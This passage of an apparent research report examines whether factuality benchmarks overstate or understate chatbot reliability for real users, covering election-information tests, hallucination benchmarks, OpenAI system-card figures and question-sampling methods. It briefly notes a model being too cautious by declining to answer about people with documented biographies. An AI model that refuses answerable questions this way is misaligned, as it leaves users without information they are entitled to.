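where *U* is the number of unsupported claims, *D* the number that the checker could not decide, and *V* the number of verifiable claims. An answer with 16 verifiable claims, two of them unsupported, scores 0.5. An answer with 64 claims and eight unsupported scores 1, although the share of unsupported claims is the same. The rule therefore favours prompts that call for long answers, which may be one reason why travel itineraries are the largest topic in FactBench (8.9%).

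GPT-4o's factual precision was 76% on the hard prompts, 81% on the moderate ones and 92% on the easy ones. A prompt's level depends on which model first answered it. Strong 2023 models such as GPT-4 had made errors on the hard prompts, and weaker models had made errors on the easy ones. Every prompt was chosen because some model had failed on it, so none of these figures estimates GPT-4o's precision on an average request.

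*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) presents AuthenHallu, a benchmark of 400 conversations taken from the same collection without selecting for errors. Each conversation has two questions and two replies. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%).

That rate includes 85 replies, out of the 251 counted, that conflicted with the user's request and nine that conflicted with the rest of the conversation. For example, one user asked how to make amphetamine, and the annotators counted the reply as a hallucination because it described the drug instead. The other 157, about 20% of all replies, conflicted with known facts.

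The way Ren and colleagues selected conversations also affects this rate, but less predictably. They excluded groups of conversations that were mainly about stories or code, which often contain little to fact-check, and this probably raised the share of replies with a factual error. They then took the conversations nearest the centre of each remaining topic, which favours typical questions over unusual ones and may have lowered that share. The annotators agreed only moderately about what counted as a hallucination, and a single annotator labelled the second half of the set.

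The replies come from 25 models from 2023, so the overall hallucination rate is weak evidence about today's products. The breakdown by topic is more informative. Hallucination rates were highest for mathematics and for dates and times, at 60% each. Questions on these topics need not involve obscure people or places, so a benchmark that improved only its mix of famous and obscure entities would still miss many of the errors that users met.

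### Voting rules in the 2026 midterms

Voting rules are a good test of local knowledge because they vary by state and sometimes by county, can change between elections, and can usually be checked against an official source.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search, and published the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

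About a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. For example, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

The companies disputed some of these findings. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

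Meta and Google had already made the objection about developer interfaces in response to an earlier test, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. The objection is fair in principle, because a product can add instructions, search and links that the underlying model lacks, but it is weaker when the web version gives similar results.

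A second test, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), sorts failures into more categories. In June, six models with web search switched on answered 15 voter questions for each of ten states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. The share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for GPT-5.5. In Spanish, the overall share fell to 55%, mainly because more answers left out something the voter needed.

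An outdated answer can do harm, as in Arizona, where voters have five calendar days after Election Day to resolve a problem with the signature on their ballot. All the models except Gemini gave the older deadline of five business days in at least one language. For the election on Tuesday 3 November, the real deadline fell on Sunday the 8th, two days before the outdated one on Tuesday the 10th.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose their states partly because the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rate they found is probably higher than a national one would be. They also asked each question only once per model and language, mostly through developer interfaces.

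Simpler questions gave better results. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers ChatGPT and Google's AI answers on basic matters such as registration and election dates. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error, but none did in January and February 2026. The second round covered three states instead of six, and many of Google's responses in that round were only links, with no written claims that could be wrong. Even so, the result suggests that products with search can now handle well-publicised basic rules.

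Answers with no factual errors could still be incomplete. When the testers asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists omitted at least one candidate. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates at the time, and every written answer about its race was incomplete. A test that checks only for false statements would pass a list that correctly named five candidates and omitted four.

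Chatbots have clearly improved since early 2024, when participants in a workshop that PBS described rated more than half of five models' answers to election questions as inaccurate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because later testing used different questions and raters.

### Questions that depend on an address or a user's circumstances

The answers to some local questions vary from street to street. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which six chatbots wrote guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots did not name the address's congressional district in 48% of the guides. When they named one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 41% of all the guides gave the right district and 11% gave the wrong one.

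ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest errors, mainly because they usually didn't name a district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. Ranking the products by wrong answers alone would favor the ones that left out the district, which is a basic part of the guide.

Some errors were unrelated to the address. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude presented two candidates for state office in Wyoming as rivals for the US Senate. The test asked for whole guides, so a chatbot had to get many details right, as in the paragraphs for WildHallucinations.

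A chatbot cannot name a user's polling place without the user's address, except by luck. States United asked for the closest polling place in a state without saying where the voter lived. ChatGPT mentioned an official election website in 88% of its replies, compared with 34% for other questions. Pointing the user to a lookup tool is the best reply, but a benchmark that accepts only the name of a polling place would mark it wrong.

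Other questions depend on what has happened to the user. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models whether an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline for changing their address could still vote. Each model replied twice, and seven of the 12 replies were outdated or inaccurate. The models often named the wrong polling place or overstated the consequences of casting a provisional ballot at the wrong one. The rules were all public, but the models reduced a set of conditions to one simple instruction.

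OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to improve their chatbots' answers about voting by giving them access to better information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would display data from Democracy Works on registration and voting locations, and Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Schaul and Duncan still found significant errors. The chatbots also sometimes answer without searching the web. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 models searched for 92% and 95% of its test questions about the midterms. The few questions answered without a search matter because only a third of the answers without a citation were complete in the test by de la Fuente and colleagues.

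Elections are unusually easy for models compared with other local subjects because officials publish the rules, journalists explain them, and AI companies prepare for the questions. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to less visible public services. Small businesses are likely to be even harder when the only source is a web page that the owner rarely updates. But a chatbot connected to current business listings might do well on opening hours, so the voting results are a poor guide to its accuracy on them. WildHallucinations includes some small firms, but Zhao and colleagues report scores only for broad fields such as finance and culture.

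### False statements about private people

In WildHallucinations, 14 of the 15 models had lower factual precision on people than on geographic entities. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on people and 94.1% on geographic entities, and the gap was wider for the small Llama-3-8B (67.1% and 86.0%). The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which also declined to answer most often, so its score may leave out the people it would have described least accurately.

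Everyone in the set had at least one usable web page, and the examples include Tom Vilsack, a former US agriculture secretary, so these were not mostly private people in the ordinary sense. We can learn even less about accuracy on private people from the other two benchmarks, FactBench and AuthenHallu. LMSYS-Chat-1M hides personal names, and both benchmarks leave out prompts or conversations with hidden parts. Protecting users' privacy is a good reason to do this, but the exclusions remove many of the questions in which a false statement could hurt someone with no public record to contradict it.

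In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children. The reply also correctly gave his home town and number of children, which would have made it more convincing to someone who knew him slightly. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it began to search the web for people's names.

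One complaint cannot show how common such errors are. People may never learn what a chatbot has told others about them, so counting complaints would probably understate the problem. A test would need to include people with no public record and give credit for declining to answer. It would also need some people with documented biographies, because a model can be too cautious, as GPT-5.4 was in Giordano and Razniewski's test.

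### Telling the causes apart

A wrong answer about a local or little-known subject can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Obscurity | Claims about a firm that few people have written about | Search, if a reliable page exists |
| Outdated sources | An old Minnesota rule about who can witness an absentee ballot | Current data, since search may return the old page |
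| Missing context | A request for the nearest polling place without an address | Asking the user, or linking to a lookup tool |
| Shared name | A question about Abe Lincoln the trombonist | Asking which person the user means |

Comparing models can help identify the cause of poor answers. In Arizona, none of the six models gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time, and the best and worst differed by only 23 percentage points. De la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that all the models had trouble finding up-to-date information. In Ohio, the rates ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the information was available but some models used it badly.

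Asking about a rule directly also helps. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count the ballot without them if the signature matches. When the testers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 replies to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained the signature check. The models could find the fact, so neither obscurity nor an outdated page explains why they left it out. A benchmark of short, direct questions would miss this kind of failure.

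Zhao and colleagues examined why 119 claims by the two Command models, which had searched the web, were marked unsupported. In 44% of cases, the search had found the right page but the model misreported it. In another 28%, the checker was wrong, and in 18% the web pages contradicted each other. The search had returned irrelevant pages in only 4% of cases, and one claim was clearly outdated. Old pages may also explain some of the contradictions, such as two pages giving different job titles for Dongmei Zhang, a scientist at Microsoft Research Asia.

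The share of search failures is low partly because WildHallucinations excludes names with no usable page and names with several meanings, the kind most likely to produce wrong search results. Because it excludes names with several meanings, it also does not measure how often people receive facts about the wrong namesake. This error is especially likely with local questions, because towns, schools and shops often share names.

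Web search can also introduce errors about subjects that would otherwise be easy to check. ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, because it relied on a small website that labelled much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself to Schaul and Duncan as "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the page.

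## Do published scores overstate reliability for users, and by how much?

Some published scores overstate reliability for users and others understate it. The size of the error depends on which questions the testers chose, whether the model could search the web, and what counted as a mistake. Changing only the mix of famous and obscure subjects can move a score by more than 20 percentage points, and adding web search can move it further.

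### The same answers under different weights

The river results from Braslavski and colleagues help isolate the effect of the subject mix, because reweighting them leaves the answers unchanged. In English, GPT-5's factual precision was 0.74 on the head, 0.63 on the torso and 0.50 on the tail, and Llama 3 8B's was 0.58, 0.42 and 0.25.

| How the rivers count | GPT-5 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the head counts | 0.74 | 0.58 |
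| Every page view counts once (a third of the weight per tier) | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Every river in the dataset counts once (81 head, 200 torso, 719 tail) | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Every river with an English Wikipedia page counts once | about 0.50 | about 0.25 |

The score in the last row is so close to the tail score because the head contains only 81 of the 40,914 rivers with a page. Even if the torso held 2,000 rivers, GPT-5 would score 0.51.

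If users asked about rivers in proportion to page views, a test of only the most-viewed rivers would overstate GPT-5's precision by 12 points, and a test that weighted all rivers equally would understate it by about as much. Testing only the most-viewed subjects would overstate precision by nine points for natural disasters and six for car models.

These estimates are rough. The page-view row treats all 81 head rivers alike, although the Yangtze has far more readers than the least-read of them. The figure in the bottom row is probably too high because the test left out rivers with very short pages, which make up more than half of all rivers with a page. The estimates also depend on the checker. When it could consult extra Wikipedia pages, GPT-5's scores were 0.66, 0.60 and 0.53, so a head-only test would overstate the model's precision by six points instead of 12.

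Page views are also only a stand-in for chatbot questions. Someone planning a boat trip on the Yare may ask a chatbot about moorings, which an encyclopedia may not cover. The 0.62 therefore describes hypothetical users who have the same interests as readers of English Wikipedia and ask only for overviews.

### Two sources of the gap

A benchmark score can differ from accuracy in real use because the mix of questions differs, or because the model does better or worse on the same kind of question. Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures, and their solution works here:

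*B* − *R* = Σ (*b* − *r*) × *p* + Σ *r* × (*p* − *q*)

*B* is the benchmark score and *R* is accuracy in real use. Both sums run over groups of questions, such as those about famous and obscure subjects. Each group has weight *b* in the benchmark and *r* in real use, and the model's accuracy on it is *p* in the benchmark and *q* in real use. The first sum is the part of the gap due to the different mix of questions, and the second is the part due to different accuracy within groups. A positive total means the benchmark overstates reliability.

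Suppose a benchmark tests a model without web search and asks mostly about famous subjects, while the product searches the web and its users ask about famous and less famous subjects equally often.

| Subjects | Weight in benchmark | Weight in real use | Accuracy in benchmark | Accuracy in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Obscure | 20% | 50% | 40% | 70% |

The benchmark score of 80% is close to the real accuracy of 82.5% only because two errors nearly cancel. The question mix inflates the score by 15 points, and the lack of search lowers it by 17.5. Correcting only one of these errors can make the score less accurate. With search on the same questions, the published score would be 90%, which is 7.5 points too high.

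The split between the two parts also depends on which accuracies are used to weight the change in mix. Using the real-use figures instead gives 7.5 points for the mix and −10 for accuracy. The total is the same but the split changes, so the parts are safer to treat as a rough guide than as exact shares.

Many things besides search affect accuracy within a group, including the length of the user's question, earlier messages and how long the model reasons. A stricter grader would also change this part of the gap, even if the answers stayed the same.

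Nobody outside the companies can apply the formula to a real chatbot, because no company has published what share of its users' questions concerns subjects at each level of fame, or how accurate its answers are at each level. But OpenAI has published some overall error rates for ChatGPT.

### GPT-5 on real and benchmark prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, covers both public benchmarks and prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. In the test on ChatGPT prompts, models answered with web search, and another model with web access then checked the answers for minor and major errors.

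The table combines the OpenAI card's SimpleQA results with the rates in three of its charts: *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The GPT-5 model gpt-5-thinking reasons before it answers, as its predecessor o3 did. The faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o.

| Prompts and what the rate counts | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
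|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With web search** | | | | |
| Production: wrong claims | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Production: answers with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| LongFact-Objects: wrong claims | 0.8% | 5.1% | – | – |
| FActScore: wrong claims | 1.0% | 5.7% | – | – |
| **Without web search** | | | | |
| LongFact-Objects: wrong claims | 1.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| FActScore: wrong claims | 3.7% | 24.2% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
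| SimpleQA: questions answered wrongly | 40% | 46% | 47% | 52% |

LongFact-Objects is the half of LongFact about particular things, such as people and places. On the other half, which covers broad concepts, 0.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims contained errors with search and 1.1% without.

The 40% error rate on SimpleQA is a share of questions, while the 4.5% on production prompts is a share of claims, so the ninefold gap between them doesn't measure how much SimpleQA exaggerates errors. The production answers by gpt-5-thinking contained 7.2 correct claims on average, so a 4.5% error rate means about one wrong claim for every three answers. Most of those errors were probably minor, since only 4.8% of answers had a major one. A SimpleQA question also asks for a single fact, so a model that doesn't know it can't write about something else instead.

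Web search makes an even larger difference. With search, GPT-5's error rate on the same SimpleQA questions falls from 40% to below 5%, based on the 95.1% accuracy that Fan and colleagues cite.

The tests also grade answers differently. Testers compare each SimpleQA answer with a stored correct answer, while o3 checked the LongFact and FActScore claims against the web. The production test used a grading model that agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims.

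The fairest comparison in the table is between production prompts and LongFact-Objects with search, since both rates count wrong claims. For gpt-5-thinking, the production rate is more than five times as high, which suggests that the model was less reliable for ChatGPT users than its LongFact score implied. But for o3, the production rate is 2.5 times as high, so multiplying a LongFact rate by a fixed number won't give the rate in real use.

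We can't tell how much of this difference comes from fame. LongFact prompts ask only for general accounts, while ChatGPT users ask for many other things. FActScore includes many little-known people, yet gpt-5-thinking's error rate on it was 1.0% with search, so obscurity alone is less likely to explain the 4.5%. The two graders may also have differed in what they counted as an error.

The type of task can matter more than either fame or search. Nature's *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reports a test in which GPT-5, without internet access, got 39% of its citations to research wrong. Someone who had seen only its 1.4% error rate on LongFact-Objects, also without search, would have expected far fewer errors.

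OpenAI does not explain how it chose "representative" prompts. They may represent only conversations that involve facts, since a poem or a translation contains few claims to check. The results are for ChatGPT, where search is on by default. OpenAI points out that many requests from developers' own products don't use search, and the rates without search are more relevant to those products.

### How OpenAI's later tests changed

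OpenAI continued to use representative prompts in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news.

That may not be an improvement on the 4.5% from August. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports that in the December card the older model, GPT-5 Thinking, got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of answers, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in August. If those second-hand figures are right, the share of wrong claims fell by three quarters while the share of answers with a major error rose by half. A better model would not produce that pattern, but a change in the prompts, the grader or the search setting could.

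Even with real prompts, a developer can test a model under better conditions than most users get. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 gave answers with errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1, in a test with search on and reasoning effort set to maximum. In August 2026 OpenAI tested the safety of newer ChatGPT models at their lowest reasoning settings, because those settings account for the vast majority of use.

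In 2026 OpenAI moved to harder prompts, taken from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that on these prompts, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports corresponding improvements over GPT-5.4 of 23% and 3%. OpenAI attributes the gap between these two figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

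A model's claims can become more accurate on average while users remain just as likely to receive an answer with an error in it, if its answers also get longer. If an answer has ten claims and each has a 4% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is about 34%, assuming errors are independent. If the error rate falls to 3.1% but the answer grows to 13 claims, the chance is still about 34%.

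OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, covers three sets of prompts: typical conversations that involve many facts, conversations flagged by users, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The main new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut error rates by roughly 60% on all three compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial set but by only about 30% on the other two, so the relative improvement, like the error rate, can depend on the prompts. OpenAI states that none of these rates measure how often errors occur in ordinary use.

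OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucination tests only on conversations in which users had flagged an error. The tests measure whether the model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, especially at the fastest settings. OpenAI warns readers not to treat these error rates as production rates, which it expects to be much lower.

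The warning is necessary because selecting difficult prompts can greatly raise a failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives an example from tests for harmful content, not factual errors. The model failed on 21% of a set of difficult prompts about harassment, more than 400 times the estimated rate of 0.05% on representative ones. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for factual errors, but a flagged set could easily have an error rate many times higher than normal use.

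Testing on flagged conversations also gives new models an advantage over the models that made the flagged errors, just as adversarial filtering puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage. The size of this advantage is unclear because OpenAI's flagged conversations come from several earlier models.

Users can flag only the errors they notice, and they are more likely to notice a mistake about their own job or town than one about a subject they have just started to learn. A flagged set therefore probably contains too many subjects users know well and too few of the errors that mislead them.

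OpenAI has also tried to estimate how often some kinds of false statement occur on representative prompts. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it had the model rewrite the last reply in recent ChatGPT conversations and used software to label the results. Fabricated facts appeared more common than with GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms and affected the two models differently.

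### The dispute over Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026 a public argument began about what a SimpleQA score means for ordinary users. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to use SimpleQA to test AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reprints the Times report. Across 4,326 searches, the summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025. In February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, they were accurate 91% of the time.

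The newspaper applied the remaining 9% to Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Other outlets repeated the calculation, and TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* put 600 million inaccurate answers a day in its headline. Multiplying all searches by 9% gives about 1.2 billion a day, or 51 million an hour.

A Google spokesperson replied that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". In a longer statement quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google also objected that the benchmark was full of errors and that one AI had graded another.

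The number of wrong answers is the number of searches multiplied by the share that produce a summary and by the error rate of those summaries. The newspaper's estimate applies the SimpleQA error rate to every search. But some searches produce no summary, as Oumi found even with SimpleQA questions, and many people search only to open a particular website.

The result changes a lot under other assumptions. Suppose half of all searches produce a summary, one summary in ten answers a question as hard as those in SimpleQA, and 1% of the rest are wrong. The overall error rate would be 1.8%, and Google would give about 5 million wrong answers an hour. That is a tenth of the figure from multiplying all searches by 9%, but still very large. All three assumptions are invented, because Google has not published the real figures.

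Google is right that SimpleQA is a poor sample of searches. Its questions are mostly niche. In one of the newspaper's examples, the summary denied that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. A 9% error rate on such questions doesn't show that 9% of ordinary searches get a wrong answer.

The error rate for ordinary searches isn't necessarily lower. SimpleQA questions have one documented answer that doesn't change, whereas people also search for news, opening hours and medical advice. The newspaper's report begins with a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He got a summary stating that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above an article about it. SimpleQA can't measure this kind of error because it has no questions about recent news. Google could resolve the question by publishing an error rate for a random sample of real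 searches.

About 3% of SimpleQA's stored answers are wrong, so the 9% error rate measured for Google's summaries could be too high or too low. If the summaries were right in all of those cases, their true error rate would be about 6%, which is still substantial. If they repeated the benchmark's mistakes, it would be about 12%.

Oumi says Google would have preferred its own benchmark, SimpleQA Verified, but that Gemini models' scores on it are within about three points of their scores on SimpleQA. Switching to SimpleQAVerified would address errors in the benchmark but would not make its questions more like what people look up.

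Oumi used GPT-5 to compare each summary with the stored answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited pages supported the summary's claims. The objection to AI grading is weaker for the 91% accuracy figure than for Oumi's findings about whether the cited pages support the claims, because matching a summary to a known answer is fairly easy. Oumi had people check a small sample of the judgements, including 25 accurate summaries.

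Oumi's method has other limits that Google did not raise in these statements. Oumi analysed only summaries whose citations linked to exact passages that its software could find, so the 91% does not cover all 4,326 questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that Google can give different answers to the same search seconds apart.

Oumi also counted a summary as correct if it answered the question, even if it got other things wrong. Search Engine Land describes a summary that correctly gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death but got the date of his death wrong. Ignoring such errors makes the summaries look more reliable than they are.

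Oumi found that only 39% of the Gemini 3 summaries were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. This figure shows how often a careful reader could have confirmed the whole summary by following its links. It is not an accuracy rate, because an unsupported claim may be true.

### The same question from different users

The dispute over AI Overviews was mainly about the mix of questions. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) examines the other part of the gap through a field test that kept the questions the same. Stanford researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to enter 13 prompts through their own accounts. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developer interface, which gives the model no information about the user.

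Answers varied more between real users than between repeated runs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, some users received answers that never appeared in the developer-interface tests. The likely reason is that chatbots personalise their replies based on saved memories, earlier conversations or settings. When the researchers added invented user profiles to their own tests, the range of answers came closer to what real users saw.

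The study shows that accuracy on the same question can differ between a benchmark and real use, but it doesn't show how much this changes average accuracy. More varied answers could be more accurate, less accurate or neither. The study used only four benchmark questions, and to avoid trivial ones, it chose questions whose answers already varied. Questions with an obvious answer would probably have shown a much smaller effect. Both models are now old, and the answers of newer chatbots that remember more about their users could vary more.

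Personalisation also means an average can hide differences between people. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time overall, it might be right 95% of the time for one person and 80% for another who asks the same questions.

### Which scores are too high and which are too low

Whether published scores overstate or understate reliability depends on the type of score. The table is for users whose chatbot searches the web when needed.

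| Type of score | Compared with the reliability that users get | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on famous subjects only | Too high | Real questions include obscure subjects, which models describe less accurately |
| LongFact, with search | Probably too high | gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong 0.8% of the time on LongFact-Objects and 4.5% on production prompts |
| SimpleQA and similar tests, without search | Too low | GPT-5's error rate on SimpleQA fell from 40% to under 5% with search |
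| SimpleQA, with search | Unclear | The subjects are obscure, but the answers are short, stable and documented |
| Conversations flagged by users | Too low | Earlier models had already failed on them |
| Share of correct claims, read as the share of error-free answers | Too high | One answer contains many claims |

The evidence that published scores misstate reliability for users is strongest for SimpleQA without search, because results on the same questions are very different once search is on. The evidence is weaker for LongFact, because the two rates came from different graders. For a product that doesn't search, a score measured without search may be too high or too low, depending on how obscure its users' questions are.

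No single correction turns a benchmark score into a reliability rate for users. In the river results, the effect of fame was 6 to 12 points for a head-only test, but those results cover only one model and one kind of subject, and they use weights based on Wikipedia. The effect on an actual chatbot's answers could be smaller if search finds the obscure facts, or larger if many questions are about subjects with no reliable page.

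### Do the rankings change too?

If one model is more accurate than another in every group of questions, changing the mix of groups can't reverse their ranking. GPT-5 had higher factual precision than Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on every tier of rivers, disasters and cars in English, so it would rank above them however those tiers were weighted.

Changing the weights can reorder two models only if each scores higher than the other on at least one group of questions. On disasters, Qwen scored 0.74 on the head and 0.42 on the tail, while Llama scored 0.72 and 0.43, and both scored 0.70 on the torso. Qwen leads if the head has more than half as much weight as the tail, and Llama leads if it has less. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the order can also change when the differences are larger.

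OpenAI's results for GPT-5 and its predecessors contain bigger reversals. GPT-4o made the fewest errors of the four models on LongFact-Objects without search but the most on SimpleQA. o3's error rate was more than four times GPT-4o's on FActScore without search, but the two rates were almost equal on production prompts with search. We can't attribute these reversals to fame alone, because search, grading and the type of task also changed between the tests.

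How a score treats abstention can also change a ranking, even when the questions stay the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 26% incorrectly because it declined to answer 52%.

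## How could benchmark questions be sampled to represent what users ask?

To estimate how often users receive false answers, a tester can draw questions at random from a record of what those users asked. People who evaluate search engines have worked on this kind of sampling for more than 20 years, and most of their methods also suit chatbots.

### Defining the population and preparing the log

The tester starts by defining the target population, including the product, country and period. One definition would be every question with a checkable factual answer that people in Britain typed into ChatGPT in October 2026, counted each time someone asked it. This gives heavy users more weight than light ones, so a tester who cares about the typical user could weight each person equally instead.

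The log should match this definition as closely as possible. *Evaluating the retrieval effectiveness of Web search engines* (Lewandowski, 2014) compared Google with Bing on queries from T-Online, a web portal with 2.9% of the German search market. The log covered about 30 million searches over several weeks of 2011. Lewandowski acknowledges that the log can represent only T-Online's users, whose habits may differ from other people's.

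The next step is to merge duplicates while keeping a count of how often people asked each question. Lewandowski used such counts to rank queries by frequency and divide them into ten segments of about 3 million searches each.

| Segments | Distinct queries | Share of distinct queries | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most frequent) | 16 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 2 to 5 | 14,838 | 1.1% | 40% |
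| 6 to 9 | 673,660 | 50.6% | 40% |
| 10 (least frequent) | 643,393 | 48.3% | 10% |

If a tester sampled from the distinct queries without weighting them by how often people searched for them, nearly half of the sample would come from a segment that accounts for a tenth of the searches. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of the 16 most frequent queries.

People ask the same thing in different words, so the tester should group questions by meaning and add up the counts within each group. The tester can then pick one of the original wordings at random to represent each group. Choosing the clearest wording would make the test easier than real use.

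The tester then picks out the questions about checkable facts. Lewandowski similarly labelled up to 360 queries from each segment as informational, navigational (typed to reach a particular website) or other, then kept up to 100 informational and 100 navigational queries from each.

Taking equal numbers of queries from each segment is fair only if informational queries are equally common in all of them. If they make up 10% of searches in the top segment and 60% in the bottom one, the bottom segment has six times as much informational traffic, but both supply 100 queries. To correct for this, the tester needs to record the share of each segment that passes the filter and weight the segment by it. The tester should also publish the share of questions that nobody could verify, since the score doesn't cover them.

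Finally, the tester groups the questions by type and by how popular their subject is. How often people type a question's exact wording doesn't measure its subject's popularity, because a question that only one person has ever typed can still be about Napoleon. Questions about subjects without a Wikipedia page need their own group, and questions about no particular entity need another.

### Drawing and weighting the questions

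In a simple random sample, every entry in the log has the same chance of selection. The share of wrong answers in the sample estimates the error rate *p*, and its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth due to chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of questions. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate will contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

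In a stratified sample, the tester draws from each group separately and then combines the results. If a group has a share *W* of users' questions, an error rate *p* and *n* sampled questions, then

overall error rate = Σ *W* × *p*

standard error = √(Σ *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Both sums run over the groups. The standard error is smallest when each group's number of questions is proportional to *W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so groups that are large or have an error rate close to 50% get more questions.

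Search researchers often sample queries in proportions that don't match how often people search for them. *On the Weakenesses of Correlation Measures used for Search Engines' Results* (2011) describes drawing equally from highly frequent, frequent and infrequent queries. *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026), a study of sponsored results in online shopping, uses 1,439 head, 21,185 middle and 7,679 tail queries. As with the equal tiers in Head-to-Tail, scores on these samples need reweighting by search frequency before their average represents a typical search.

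The third method, probability-proportional sampling, draws from the list of distinct questions and gives each one a chance in proportion to how often people asked it. Astrakhantsev, Chittajallu and colleagues (2022), who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, describe a simple way to do this. Each question gets a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and a program computes

*u*^(1/*w*)

where *w* is the number of times people asked the question. The tester takes the questions with the highest results. For example, a question that people asked 100 times and that draws 0.5 scores 0.993. A question that one person asked would have to draw a number above 0.993 to beat it.

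Whatever the method, the tester can correct for unequal chances with the inverse-probability estimator, also called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

estimated number of wrong answers = Σ *f* × *e* / π

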